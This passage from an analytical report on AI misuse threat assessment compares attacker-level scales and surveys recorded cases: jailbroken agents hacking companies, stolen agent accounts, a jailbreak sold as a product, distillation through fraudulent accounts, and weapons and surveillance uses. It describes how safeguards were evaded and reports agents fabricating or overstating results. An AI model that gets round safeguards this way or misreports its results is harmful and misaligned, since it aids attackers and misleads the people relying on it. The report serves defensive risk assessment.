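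| A poor expert who can find unknown weaknesses | About OC2 | "Expert" skill, "individual" resources | Sophisticated |
| A disgruntled engineer on the developer's research team | OC3 | A disgruntled insider, at any level of skill | No clear place |

An amateur with money can often buy the missing skill, but hiring criminals takes contacts and time, and risks fraud or exposure. The expert's low rating on RAND's scale makes sense for stealing parameters, which may take a long campaign against a guarded network. It makes much less sense for jailbreaks and prompt injection. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the largest group of reusable attacks came from a single participant, so one talented person with an account may be more dangerous than a well-funded gang.

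In *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?*, Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart describe a method from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, for rating an adversary's capability, intent and targeting. They note that many adversaries show a mixture of levels and that organisations can account for these mixtures differently. Two careful assessors can therefore rate the same adversary differently without either being wrong.

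The engineer is the hardest of the three to place because RAND designed its levels so that each includes all the capacities of those below, and insiders don't fit that pattern. A researcher who already has access to the parameters doesn't need to hack in, and may be unable to carry out a hack that an OC2 professional would find routine. RAND puts insiders at OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a crime syndicate, although the measures only partly overlap. A developer that stops at SL2 has no specific protection against insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks at that level.

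Insiders outside the research team can also mount minimum-knowledge attacks. OASIS Open counts contractors, consultants and temporary workers as insiders, and includes people who cause harm by accident. Any employee who can edit a page on the internal website, for example, can plant a prompt injection there. Richer attackers can also recruit or plant an insider through bribery, extortion or getting an agent hired, all of which RAND lists as ways to steal a model.

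### When the attack needs little skill

All three scales rank attackers largely by ability. With a copied jailbreak, a casual user and an intelligence officer start from much the same position, so a ranking by ability is a poor guide to which of them will succeed. Similarly, in ordinary computer security, some routes into a system work mainly because of the defender's mistakes. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged several such routes feasible even for OC1 attackers, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees.

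Records of real misuse also suggest that technical skill is a poor predictor of risk. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Because technical skill was part of the profile, they removed it from the score and compared it with the rest. The correlation was 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of attack techniques an account used was a similarly weak predictor, with a correlation of 0.27. The one attacker they single out for a score of 100 used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk attackers. That attacker stood out for building a system in which an AI agent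 carried out many stages of the attack by itself.

The correlation may understate the importance of skill, because Anthropic could study only the accounts it had caught, and the most skilled attackers are presumably the best at avoiding detection. From the accounts it had caught, Anthropic chose those it knew most about. The score also measures how concerning each case is, not how much damage the attacker did.

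If skill no longer separates the levels of attacker, the number of people at each level matters more. Suppose an attack works once in 200 attempts and 10,000 people each try it once. About 50 will succeed, and their skill will make little difference. RAND similarly warns that its estimates cover a single operation, and that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. Once basic security is in place, a developer worried about stolen parameters can largely ignore casual users. But casual users may account for most successful jailbreaks, though probably not for most of the resulting harm.

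The harm from an attack depends largely on the attacker's intent. Most people who jailbreak a chatbot out of curiosity will do nothing with the answer, but a fraudster may use the same jailbreak to write thousands of scam messages. Counting everyone able to mount an attack will therefore greatly overstate the threat, unless the assessor also estimates how many of them want to cause harm.

Persistence now partly substitutes for skill. Repeated attempts made prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 far more likely to succeed. Someone prepared to spend a week opening new accounts and trying variants may therefore do better than a more skilled person who gives up after an hour. Organised groups and states can pay people to keep trying, or automate the attempts.

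Even after an AI system's safeguards fail, what attackers can do with it depends on their expertise in the harmful field. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, examined traces that attackers left when using AI. Most had persuaded models to comply without sophisticated techniques, but their results depended heavily on the skill they already had. Novices had limited success and produced malicious tools of limited capability, while advanced users built far more complex ones. Hamin and Scott saw part of the reason in a small experiment in June 2023, in which people with different levels of experience completed hacking exercises using either ChatGPT or a search engine. The chatbot helped novices write working code faster, but it also gave them wrong answers that were hard for them to catch.

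Models have improved greatly since 2023, and the gap between novice and expert hackers has probably narrowed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes lone criminals, a politically motivated hacker and a state espionage operator who each sustained campaigns against several victims, work that would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. Anthropic concludes that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. These were the most notable cases it found, so they don't show what most attackers achieve.

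The result may not apply to other fields. An AI agent can run the code it writes and try again if it fails, so the user doesn't need to understand the mistake. A beginner making a chemical gets slower and less clear feedback, and some mistakes are dangerous. An assessor should therefore rate an attacker's field expertise separately for each kind of harm.

### How attacks pass from skilled people to unskilled ones

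Most people who use an attack could not have invented it. They get it through diffusion, in which skilled people find a weakness and unskilled people then obtain the means to exploit it. This usually happens in stages, and at each stage the next user needs to understand less. Someone discovers that an attack is possible, someone then turns it into a text to copy or a program to run, and other people pass that on or sell it.

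The STIX scale reflects this division of labour, since attackers at its four lowest levels all depend on weaknesses that other people have found. OASIS Open also has a category for companies that develop and sell attack tools and services, often letting their customers choose the targets. A rich amateur can therefore buy attacks that would take far more skill to develop. Casual users can also get attacks for free, because a researcher who posts a jailbreak to warn developers gives it to everyone who reads the post.

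Whole methods can spread between attackers, as well as single tricks. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI agents to run most of a hacking campaign. By August 2026, Anthropic had seen the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, and noted that anyone could download software that reproduces much of it. If the later attackers learned the method from the first group or from that software, it took about nine months to reach individuals. But some may have thought of it independently, because using an agent to automate hacking is a fairly obvious idea.

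Attack methods spread much more slowly when the discoverer keeps them secret. RAND cites methods that states developed years or decades before anyone else found them. Jailbreaks seem likely to spread faster than most hacking tools, because many people who find them want credit or prize money and a jailbreak may be just a piece of text. Access and field expertise don't spread this way, since reading about an attack doesn't give anyone laboratory experience or a way into a company's network.

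Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a thief who lacks the computing power or talent to use a stolen AI technique might sell it to someone who has both. A low-skilled attacker who gains access by luck can therefore end up supplying a state, and an assessor who dismisses the thief as harmless will overlook that risk.

An attack has separate grades for how hard it is to find and how hard it is to use, which correspond to two points on the range from casual users to states. The further apart these points are, the more the risk would grow if the attack became public. If only an expert could find an attack but any casual user could copy it, publication may increase the number of people able to use it from a handful to millions within days.

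### Do tiers give false precision?

One objection to ranking attackers in levels is that it makes guesses look like measurements. RAND's budgets rise tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold to OC3, tenfold to OC4 and a hundredfold to OC5. Nothing changes abruptly at $10,000, and a skilled person with $50,000 falls between two levels. The estimates of what each level can do are also uncertain. RAND calls its scores a "center of mass" of expert opinion, not a mathematical average, and reports that the experts agreed much less about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. It also acknowledges that funding, expertise, staff, access and infrastructure vary separately, and that combining them in one scale is a simplification.

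RAND defends ranking attackers by capability on the grounds that developers can't otherwise match safeguards to threats. A company deciding whether to isolate its servers or vet its staff needs a more specific answer than "it depends on the attacker". RAND argues that when each organisation defines its own threats, they can reach wildly different ideas of what good security requires. Those differences are less tolerable when a stolen model could endanger the public than when only the organisations' own money is at stake. Shared levels also let outsiders check a company's promises. When Anthropic's policy refers to security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", a regulator can look up what that involves.

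This defence is convincing for parameter theft, where stopping stronger attackers mostly takes more of the same protection. It is weaker for minimum-knowledge attacks, because attackers at different levels may call for different safeguards. Identity checks might deter thousands of casual users but not a state with a supply of false identities. Close monitoring of a few sensitive topics might catch an expert-backed team but miss ordinary fraud. If a higher level doesn't include the protections of the levels below it, moving a developer "up a level" has no clear meaning.

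The sensible compromise is to rate an attacker's skill, money, persistence, intent, access and field expertise separately, and to assign an overall level only when a decision requires one. That level should then depend on the rating that matters most for the attack, which is access to the training data for data poisoning, and expertise in the field for a copied jailbreak that could help someone make a weapon. The rich amateur would rank low for the weapon but might rank high for the poisoning, if the money could buy websites whose text developers collect for training.

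## Recorded attacks by people with little skill

Casual users and low-skilled criminals rank at the bottom of every scale of attackers, and recorded cases give some idea of how much they can do. In the older cases, fraudsters had to get past predictive systems, such as image classifiers, to obtain money. In the newer ones, from 2026, people got general-purpose AI agents to break into computers for them.

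### A face check and a phishing detector

ID.me is a US company that verifies people's identities for government agencies, partly by checking their faces. According to Vassilev and colleagues' catalogue for NIST, the company found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face check in the second half of 2020. The attackers wanted the unemployment benefits that states were paying during the Covid pandemic. Some wore masks, some showed the camera a picture or video of another person, and some used deepfakes (AI-generated likenesses). The catalogue also mentions a later case in which, according to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man wearing various wigs got fake driving licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million benefit fraud.

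Wearing a mask in front of a camera is an evasion attack, and the attacker needs to know only that the camera is there. ID.me's count of 80,000 attempts includes only those it noticed, so we don't know how many others got through, and one persistent fraudster may have made many of them. The count does show how often an easy attack can be tried when passing an identity check gives access to money.

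*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports the second case, which involves a commercial phishing detector. The detector examines images of web pages to find fakes that imitate a bank or a shop to steal passwords. Several models each judge a different aspect of the page, and human analysts review the pages that the models can't classify confidently. Among 4,600 such samples, the paper identifies 100 images that someone had altered to mislead the detector. The edits were simple, such as cropping, masking and blurring, and showed no sign of optimisation, the repeated calculation of small changes on which most published evasion attacks depend.

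The gradients in the title measure how the model's answer would shift if each part of the input changed slightly. Much academic work on evasion consists of better ways to compute or estimate them. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers rarely do this, because they care about the cost of an attack and cheap methods often work. They add that the people who defend commercial systems know this, and so haven't prioritised defences against the academic attacks. They want researchers to study whole systems instead of isolated models, and to consider the cost of attacks.

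The evidence is limited because the 4,600 samples were those that the detector was unsure about. A page that fooled the detector completely would never have reached an analyst, and skilled attackers are the most likely to produce such pages. Attackers may also keep to simple edits only as long as those work. But neither point makes simple attacks less common than they appear, which is what matters when assessing low-skilled attackers. Much of the research that Suya and colleagues survey also involves a harder task than fraudsters face, since the altered picture usually has to look normal to a person. The fraudsters could hope that nobody at ID.me was watching for a mask in 80,000 video checks. An assessor who grades evasion only from published experiments will therefore tend to overestimate the skill it takes.

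### When the AI system is the attacker's tool

The ID.me fraud consisted mostly of fooling the company's model. When someone uses an AI agent to hack a company, the attack on the AI system is only the first step. The attacker has to get past the AI developer's safeguards, and then the agent has to get past the victim's defences, such as updated software, strong passwords and login codes. Either can fail while the other holds, and readers can rarely tell from a headline about "AI hacking" which one failed.

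Three investigations from 2026 contain enough detail to separate the two. In June, OALABS, a malware research group, reported on a man who had breached at least 14 companies. In October, NorForge, a security company, described a hacker whose break-ins cost about $50 each. In November, SOCRadar, a threat-monitoring company, published two reports on an operator it calls BabidiGhost.

| | The 14 companies | The $50 break-ins | BabidiGhost |
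|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | At least 14 companies breached | More than 100 companies breached; more than 1,200 sites tried | More than 50 targets in the first report; 1,093 servers taken over in the second |
| AI used | Claude Opus 4.5, some GPT-5.2-Codex | Apparently DeepSeek and Claude Code | A jailbroken agent running a DeepSeek model |
| Model bill | Probably other people's, since the agents were stolen | About $5,000 | About $27 on record |
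| Investigators' view of the attacker | Inexperienced | Prolific, and did almost none of the work | Low skill, later low to moderate |
| What gave the attacker away | Agents left on a server whose owner noticed | An AI platform left open to the internet | A home directory left open to the internet |

### The man who breached 14 companies

OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an attacker who broke into a server and used it as a base for further attacks. He installed two agents there that write and run code, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The server's owner found them, copied the attacker's whole working directory and gave it to the researchers. The directory held the logs of more than 1,000 agent sessions, including the attacker's orders and each action the agents took.

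The attacker's orders to Claude are the best evidence that he knew little. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, many were vague and only a few words long, and Claude worked out the rest. It researched the services a company had exposed to the internet, identified likely weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them, checked that the access worked and collected the data. It then wrote a report on each successful break-in, estimating in dollars what the stolen material might be worth.

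Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards rarely hindered the attacker. OALABS counted nine policy blocks from Claude and one from Codex, and he got past most of them. The majority came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data. That is understandable, because until then his work looked much like that of security professionals, who break into systems with the owner's permission. But a block at that stage comes after the data has left the victim's network. He eventually got his list of ways to profit, though nothing in the logs confirms that he earned any money.

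The attacker would have been hard to stop with account checks, because he used a Claude agent stolen from a software developer, who had been using it for website design and other harmless work. Someone broke into the developer's server on 2 February 2026, and the whole installation was copied to the attacker's machine two weeks later. His archives also held other stolen agents. An AI company that suspends such an account also cuts off a paying customer.

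OALABS points out that both models were at least one generation old by then, which may have made them more willing to help. Its researchers still oppose broader refusals because they expect these to hamper defenders more than attackers, who can turn to older or less restrictive models. That argument is strong for this attacker, who needed only a competent coding agent, but it would be weaker for a task that only the newest models can do.

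He was careless with his own identity as well as with the server. He asked Claude to improve his CV, which gave his full name, education and location, and later confirmed his home internet address to Claude.

### BabidiGhost

BabidiGhost typed 1,801 orders in nine days, in plain, misspelled French. His AI agent wrote the scanning tools, the attack code and the scripts for stealing data. When a defence blocked it, the agent rewrote its tools and changed tactics without being told to. He had trouble finding the files it produced, according to ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026), which summarises SOCRadar's first report.

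The jailbroken agent came from the toolkit of BlackHatSect0r, a more skilled French-speaking group that SOCRadar had described in September, so he didn't have to defeat the model's safeguards himself. Over the nine days, the agent sent its model 5,779 requests, and only 41 refusals (0.7%) survived. This jailbreak was therefore much harder to find than to use, and the method took at most a couple of months to reach a man who couldn't have built it.

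Anthropic concluded from its study of banned accounts that orchestration, meaning how an attacker organises agents to carry out an operation, now separates high-risk from low-risk attackers better than technical skill does. BabidiGhost, however, got most of his orchestration ready-made. If that becomes common, orchestration will still be a useful sign that an operation is dangerous, but a poor guide to the person running it.

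The victims' defences worked much better than the model's. SOCRadar examined 14 of the more than 50 targets in depth and found that two had been breached, three had been partly breached and four had resisted. The agent only gathered information about the other five. Login codes from an authenticator app defeated 11 password-guessing scripts. The agent found 49 internet addresses belonging to banks but couldn't reach any of them, because the banks accepted connections only from approved places. Faisal (2026), in *A Low-Skilled Hacker Let a Jailbroken AI Agent Rob European Banks*, adds that a cryptocurrency exchange withstood more than 180 attack scripts. The agent got in through outdated programs, weak passwords or other openings the victims had left. The losses were still serious: an insurer's customer database and about 8.6 gigabytes of files from more than 13 Belgian municipalities.

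In the first report, the operation ended on 14 November, when the model provider revoked the key that gave the agent access to its model. A week later, SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) described a second server and a much larger operation, in which the agent had taken over 1,093 servers running Metabase, a program that companies use to look at their own databases. ThreatRoundup's *One Man, One Jailbroken AI Agent, 1,093 Hijacked Metabase Servers* (2026) reports that the operator was still giving orders on 25 November, so revoking the key had at most interrupted him.

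BabidiGhost's agent compromised about 5.5% of the 19,979 servers it targeted, so the large total reflects the number of attempts more than skill. SOCRadar found no previously unknown weakness in either set of evidence. The low success rate hardly mattered because the recorded model bill was only about $27, or two to three cents per compromised server. That figure excludes the machines he hijacked to run the operation, but he didn't pay for those.

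The agent also made up results at least once, so SOCRadar counts only damage for which it has other evidence. An operator who lacks the skill to check such claims may still waste days on a break-in that never happened.

### Break-ins at $50 each

NorForge's case is the weakest evidence about skill, although the attacker did the least work. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, describes how the researcher Snorre Fagerland searched the internet for accidentally exposed copies of Cairn, an open-source platform for running teams of AI agents. Fagerland found about two dozen copies being used maliciously and could watch the hackers at work.

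The most prolific attacker was a Chinese speaker who began on 25 September and used agents to attack online shops in the US, Canada, Australia and Japan. The instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. The agents broke into about one site in twelve, and a successful break-in typically took them about 23 hours. Fagerland divided the estimated $5,000 model bill by the number of successes to get a cost of $50 per break-in.

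Short instructions don't prove that someone lacks skill. An expert who trusts a capable assistant will also be brief, and these instructions set out the hacker's preferred tactics, which suggests some knowledge of how break-ins work. The sophistication that impressed Fagerland came from the agents. At one large company, they found no flaws in the main application, so they searched public records for related systems, found a control panel and worked for hours on a subtle flaw in it. "It's not script kiddie stuff," Fagerland said, using the trade's name for beginners who run other people's tools. The case is good evidence that skilled work now takes little human effort, but BabidiGhost is better evidence on whether a beginner could have commissioned it.

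The campaign's budget also doesn't fit the published scales well. At $5,000, it is above the $1,000 limit of RAND's lowest level, while BabidiGhost's recorded spending is far below it. Yet the number of servers BabidiGhost took over is about ten times the number of companies the Chinese speaker breached. The two figures measure different things, since a neglected dashboard is a much easier target than a company's main website, but they suggest that money is a poor way to rank attackers whose labour costs almost nothing.

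It is harder to say which safeguards failed, because the campaign appears to have mixed two developers' products and an assessor can't attribute all of it to either one. The harm to victims is also uncertain. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. The farm-equipment maker Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said the hacker had reached only a separate site with product support information.

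### What attackers' prompt logs add

Single cases reach the news because a victim was badly harmed. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026), a study published for Cisco Talos in August, is useful because it also includes people who got nowhere. Its logs of sessions with Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini show what each person wanted, what the AI did and how well it worked.

Most of these people were skilled in at least one area. One ran a bulk-mail operation and knew a great deal about how email providers judge senders, but Biasini rates the same person's programming as novice to intermediate. The AI built and ran the whole platform, which worked badly. An authentication signature that large email providers look for failed on every message, Gmail began to limit the mail, and the AI spent much of its time repairing faults caused by its own earlier changes. Another attacker,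 a French speaker with moderate operating skills, used AI to turn public research on a known flaw into a system for stealing passwords and keys. The target list had 9,180 machines, and the stolen files came from 54 of them, about 0.6%.

A third person, who may have been doing partly legitimate testing, had to ask how to run the code the AI wrote. The AI tried about 1.9 million passwords against a website for this person and never got in.

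These results are modest compared with BabidiGhost's, most likely because he had a toolkit that skilled people had assembled and a very large supply of neglected servers. Most of the novices Biasini describes had built their own tools with the AI's help and couldn't tell what was wrong with them. Agents also improved in the three months between the Talos study and SOCRadar's reports. Assessors should therefore expect a beginner's results to depend heavily on tools that other people have already packaged.

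Safeguards intervened in some of the sessions, but inconsistently. A model refused to run a risky attack on a live website without written permission, then helped the same person with password guessing elsewhere. One apparent novice hoped to be paid for reporting flaws, and the model often required proof of permission and declined the more dangerous steps. In another case, the AI objected only after building a tool for flooding websites with traffic. One attacker gave up on a model that kept refusing and finished the job with an uncensored one. The first model's refusals delayed the attack but did not prevent it, and estimates of marginal risk should account for this kind of result.

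In Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Biasini said he had hoped the models would offer more protection. He acknowledged that this is difficult, since people who look for vulnerabilities for a living need the same help as attackers. Some of the attackers appeared to be using AI accounts stolen from companies, as the thief in the OALABS case did. ZeroFox, a threat-intelligence company, reports that criminals buy such access and jailbroken chatbots in volume.

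### Why careless attackers dominate the record

Investigators learned about each of these agent users because the user made a mistake. BabidiGhost and the Chinese speaker left their systems open to the internet, the man who breached 14 companies left his agents on a stranger's server, and Talos got its logs through similar mistakes. SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) describes the theft of 737,793 payment cards, a case that became public on 30 November. SOCRadar discovered the theft through an exposed attacker server.

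Reporters and investigators treat poor secrecy as a sign of inexperience, and in general it probably is. But if only attackers who make such mistakes enter the record, then every attacker in it will have made one, including any experts. The exposed server therefore adds almost nothing to the evidence that a particular attacker was a beginner. Failing to find one's own files or asking how to run a program is much better evidence, because investigators didn't need either to discover the case.

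More careful attackers may be using AI without leaving much evidence. BushidoToken, a researcher who tracks ransomware daily, observes in *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools* (2026) that newer, sloppier crews visibly experiment with autonomous agents, while most established gangs don't seem to. One small crew even ran its agents from the same server as its public website. BushidoToken thinks the established gangs probably use models on their own machines for jobs such as writing scripts and sorting stolen documents, which is nearly invisible from outside. They may also in fact use agents less, since a gang with reliable methods has less to gain from an erratic agent and more to lose if the agent draws attention inside a well-guarded network. Nobody can tell from published cases what share of AI-assisted attackers are beginners.

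Beginners who fail are also missing from the records. Someone who spends an evening arguing with a chatbot and gives up has no victims, so no investigator writes a report. The most useful published figures for an assessor are those that include failures, such as the 19,979 servers that BabidiGhost's agent targeted or the 1,200 sites in NorForge's case. Even these figures cover only attackers who kept going long enough for someone to notice them.

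Security companies choose which of their discoveries to publish, and they sell protection against what they describe. This gives them a commercial reason to publicize a jailbroken agent robbing banks rather than a novice with a broken mail server. ZeroFox made a similar complaint about its own industry after AI agents ran ransomware attacks. Vendors presented such attacks as something any criminal would soon be able to buy, but in the third quarter of 2026 the criminal markets that ZeroFox watches sold only the components. ZeroFox does expect that to change.

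These incentives affect which cases people hear about more than whether the cases are true. OALABS had complete session logs. In NorForge's case, Reuters itself went through the hacker's activity to identify the victims, and several of the companies then confirmed an incident. The evidence for BabidiGhost is mainly SOCRadar's own reading of the servers, and SOCRadar's two reports, a week apart, differed greatly on how large the operation was and whether it had ended. An assessor can rely on such reports to establish that a person with little skill has done something at least once. A sample chosen in another way is a useful check on how often it happens. Anthropic's 832 banned accounts are one such sample, because the company's own detection picked them out, although they leave out anyone who uses only another developer's model.

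## Recorded attacks by organised and state-backed groups

It isn't obvious what a crime syndicate or an intelligence service would add if a man who has trouble finding his own files can take over a thousand servers. The fullest evidence on this question is in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, grouped into seven areas of harm.

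| Area of harm | State bodies and their suspected agents | Companies and contractors | Criminals, activists and others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | A Russian espionage group; a Chinese-speaking espionage team | None | Extortion gangs; thieves who resell AI access; a French-speaking activist |
| Influence operations | Staff of Russian state media; Iranian propaganda institutions; an operation directed from the UAE | A French advertising agency; a Turkish technology company | Lone operators in Bangladesh and Kenya; an exiled Iranian opposition movement |
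| Surveillance | Chinese and Iranian security bodies | A commercial surveillance vendor; contractors, including one in Mali | None |
| Conventional weapons | Chinese military researchers and analysts | A Chinese defence manufacturer; a Moscow design bureau | A cell in northern Yemen; Russian freelancers |
| Biological misuse | Scientists on state-supported programmes | Resellers of access to Claude | A researcher with no reported state link |
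| Scams and fraud | None | A Chinese app studio | None |
| Model extraction | None | Seven Chinese AI companies | None |

The table follows Anthropic's attributions, some of which are tentative. Anthropic has only low confidence that the person who tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria was a contractor and not a Chinese state officer. Two members of the Chinese-speaking espionage team were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a job at a security company, so the team is hard to place on a scale that ranks states highest.

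### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign whose methods later spread to lone individuals. In mid-September 2025, the company detected what it believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

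Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

The group resembled the amateurs in two ways. It relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that any security tester can download, and its own software mainly connected them to the AI. It also got past Claude's safeguards with a false story about who its members were.

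The group's resources mattered more before and after the break-ins than during them. Claude often overstated its findings, and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. BabidiGhost's agent also made up results, but a professional team is much better able to notice this than a lone beginner. There is also evidence that the group handed its access to other teams for longer operations, whereas a lone beginner has to find a use for whatever the agent obtains.

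A lone attacker can still have the higher success rate. The French-speaking activist in the September report reached the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets, or one in three. But the targets were political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, which are presumably easier to break into than government agencies and major technology companies.

The Russian espionage group in the same report relied more on persistence. Anthropic found that the group had targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them connected with Ukraine, European governments or the defence industry. When a security product detected the group's malware, the group's AI agents modified the malware until the product no longer detected it. The group also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, apparently to reach particular guests. Such an indirect method is mainly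 useful to an attacker who has time and is after a specific person.

### Model extraction and the value of many accounts

Model extraction takes many queries, so it favours attackers who can obtain many accounts. The usual method is distillation, or training one model on the answers of another. Developers often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The September report accused seven developers and gave counts for five of them.

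| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, February disclosure | Exchanges with Claude, September disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
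| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

The February total of more than 16 million exchanges averages about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could produce in ordinary work. A single request may also look harmless. The campaigns stood out because hundreds of accounts sent variations of the same request tens of thousands of times. Alibaba's campaign was much more intense, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 a day per account.

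The attackers could get accounts through proxy services that resell access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed extraction traffic with requests from unrelated customers. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

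Money and multiple accounts also let attackers experiment. Anthropic tries to stop customers from copying Claude's internal reasoning, which is especially useful for training other models. One developer sent more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way round this safeguard. Almost all failed, but the few that worked became the basis of a larger campaign. Someone with only one account would probably have lost it long before finding a method that worked. Claude's answers are also worth far more to a company with the staff and computing power to train a model on them.

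Fortune (2026) presented the February claims as allegations, and an assessor should treat the counts the same way. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns with high confidence, through technical records and in some cases with the help of other companies. However, it competes with the companies it accuses and argues for the export controls that restrict their supply of chips. Shared proxy networks also make attribution difficult. Some accounts that carried Alibaba's traffic also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The September counts total about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total, but some of that increase may come from better detection.

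### Selling a jailbreak as a product

A Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim posted a tutorial on jailbreaking Claude to a criminal forum in March 2026. On 21 June, Trim returned to advertise a finished product built on the same jailbreaks, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*. (Mascellino dates the tutorial to 31 March, but Cato Networks (2026), the security company that investigated Trim, gives 13 March.)

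The product scanned websites for weaknesses and produced a report. It combined Claude, Zhipu's GLM-5 model and 14 conventional scanning tools. Trim bought access to Claude from a reseller for $4, so the product mainly required skill and a few months of work.

It is unclear how well the product worked or whether anyone paid for it. Its capabilities are known mainly from Trim's advertising, and Mascellino reports an offer of free access for the first 50 testers but no sales. The case is good evidence that one person can package a jailbreak for others within months, but only weak evidence of a large market.

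Trim's use of two models is typical of better-organised attackers. The app studio in Anthropic's report ran more than 20 dating apps and assigned separate jobs to different companies' models. Claude played more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. A second company's model suggested replies to paid human workers, who also made the video calls that Claude could not, and a third model produced images. Because the work was split, no supplier saw the whole deception, and each conversation with Claude looked like ordinary role-play.

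### Expertise and the means to act

In the conventional weapons cases, the attackers mostly brought their own expertise and hardware and used Claude for software engineering. The cell in Yemen was working on guided rockets and longer-range missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but not all. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours its members asked Claude why it had failed. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell had put a working weapon into service.

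The five biological cases also involved trained people, all of them working scientists. Anthropic connects four of the cases to state-supported research or to state or military institutes. It doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and it withholds the names of the institutions and countries.

Anthropic found the first case after an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. Investigators then found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models. In the second and third cases, the users had hidden their locations, and the third account shared connections with a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases for breaking its rules on which countries may use Claude. It learned of their links to state programmes from what the scientists had told the model.

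The filter did little to stop the last two scientists, because Anthropic had designed it mainly to keep novices away from known biological weapons. Anthropic argues that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated attacker, since an expert can describe the same work as medical research. That makes malicious experts harder to detect and innocent experts look suspicious. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, so expertise and a government employer are poor evidence of a weapons programme.

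Some attacks require powers that only a government has. A consultant, probably working with Mali's intelligence service, used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. Many programmers could have written such software with an AI's help, but very few could have connected it to every network in a country. Banning the consultant stopped further development with Claude, but it did not stop the surveillance because the system runs on local models.

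OpenAI's February 2026 report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user asked the model to edit progress reports on "cyber special operations", the user's term for campaigns against dissidents and foreign critics. According to one progress report, the operations had 300 staff in a single province. Nationwide, they seemed to involve at least hundreds of people and thousands of fake accounts.

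All these people attracted a very small audience. According to one of the user's reports, a unit made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them (0.3%) received more than 300 shares or comments. More worryingly, the user said that operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, and that officers in China arrested and interrogated a young woman over a pro-Taiwan post. OpenAI could confirm only some of the user's claims, but if they are true, the state's main advantage over an amateur with the same chatbot was its control of the police.

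In another case from OpenAI's report, a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt. Six of them later appeared on X under different accounts. The most viewed had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The same model wrote both from the same prompt, so the difference in views probably came mostly from the accounts.

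Anthropic's influence cases fit this explanation, since the content that reached the most real people went out through state media such as radio and television. A group can work for a government and still lack an audience. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a network whose operators probably worked for a private company with Chinese provincial governments as clients, yet most of the posts that OpenAI found got little or no response.

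### Are simple methods all they have?

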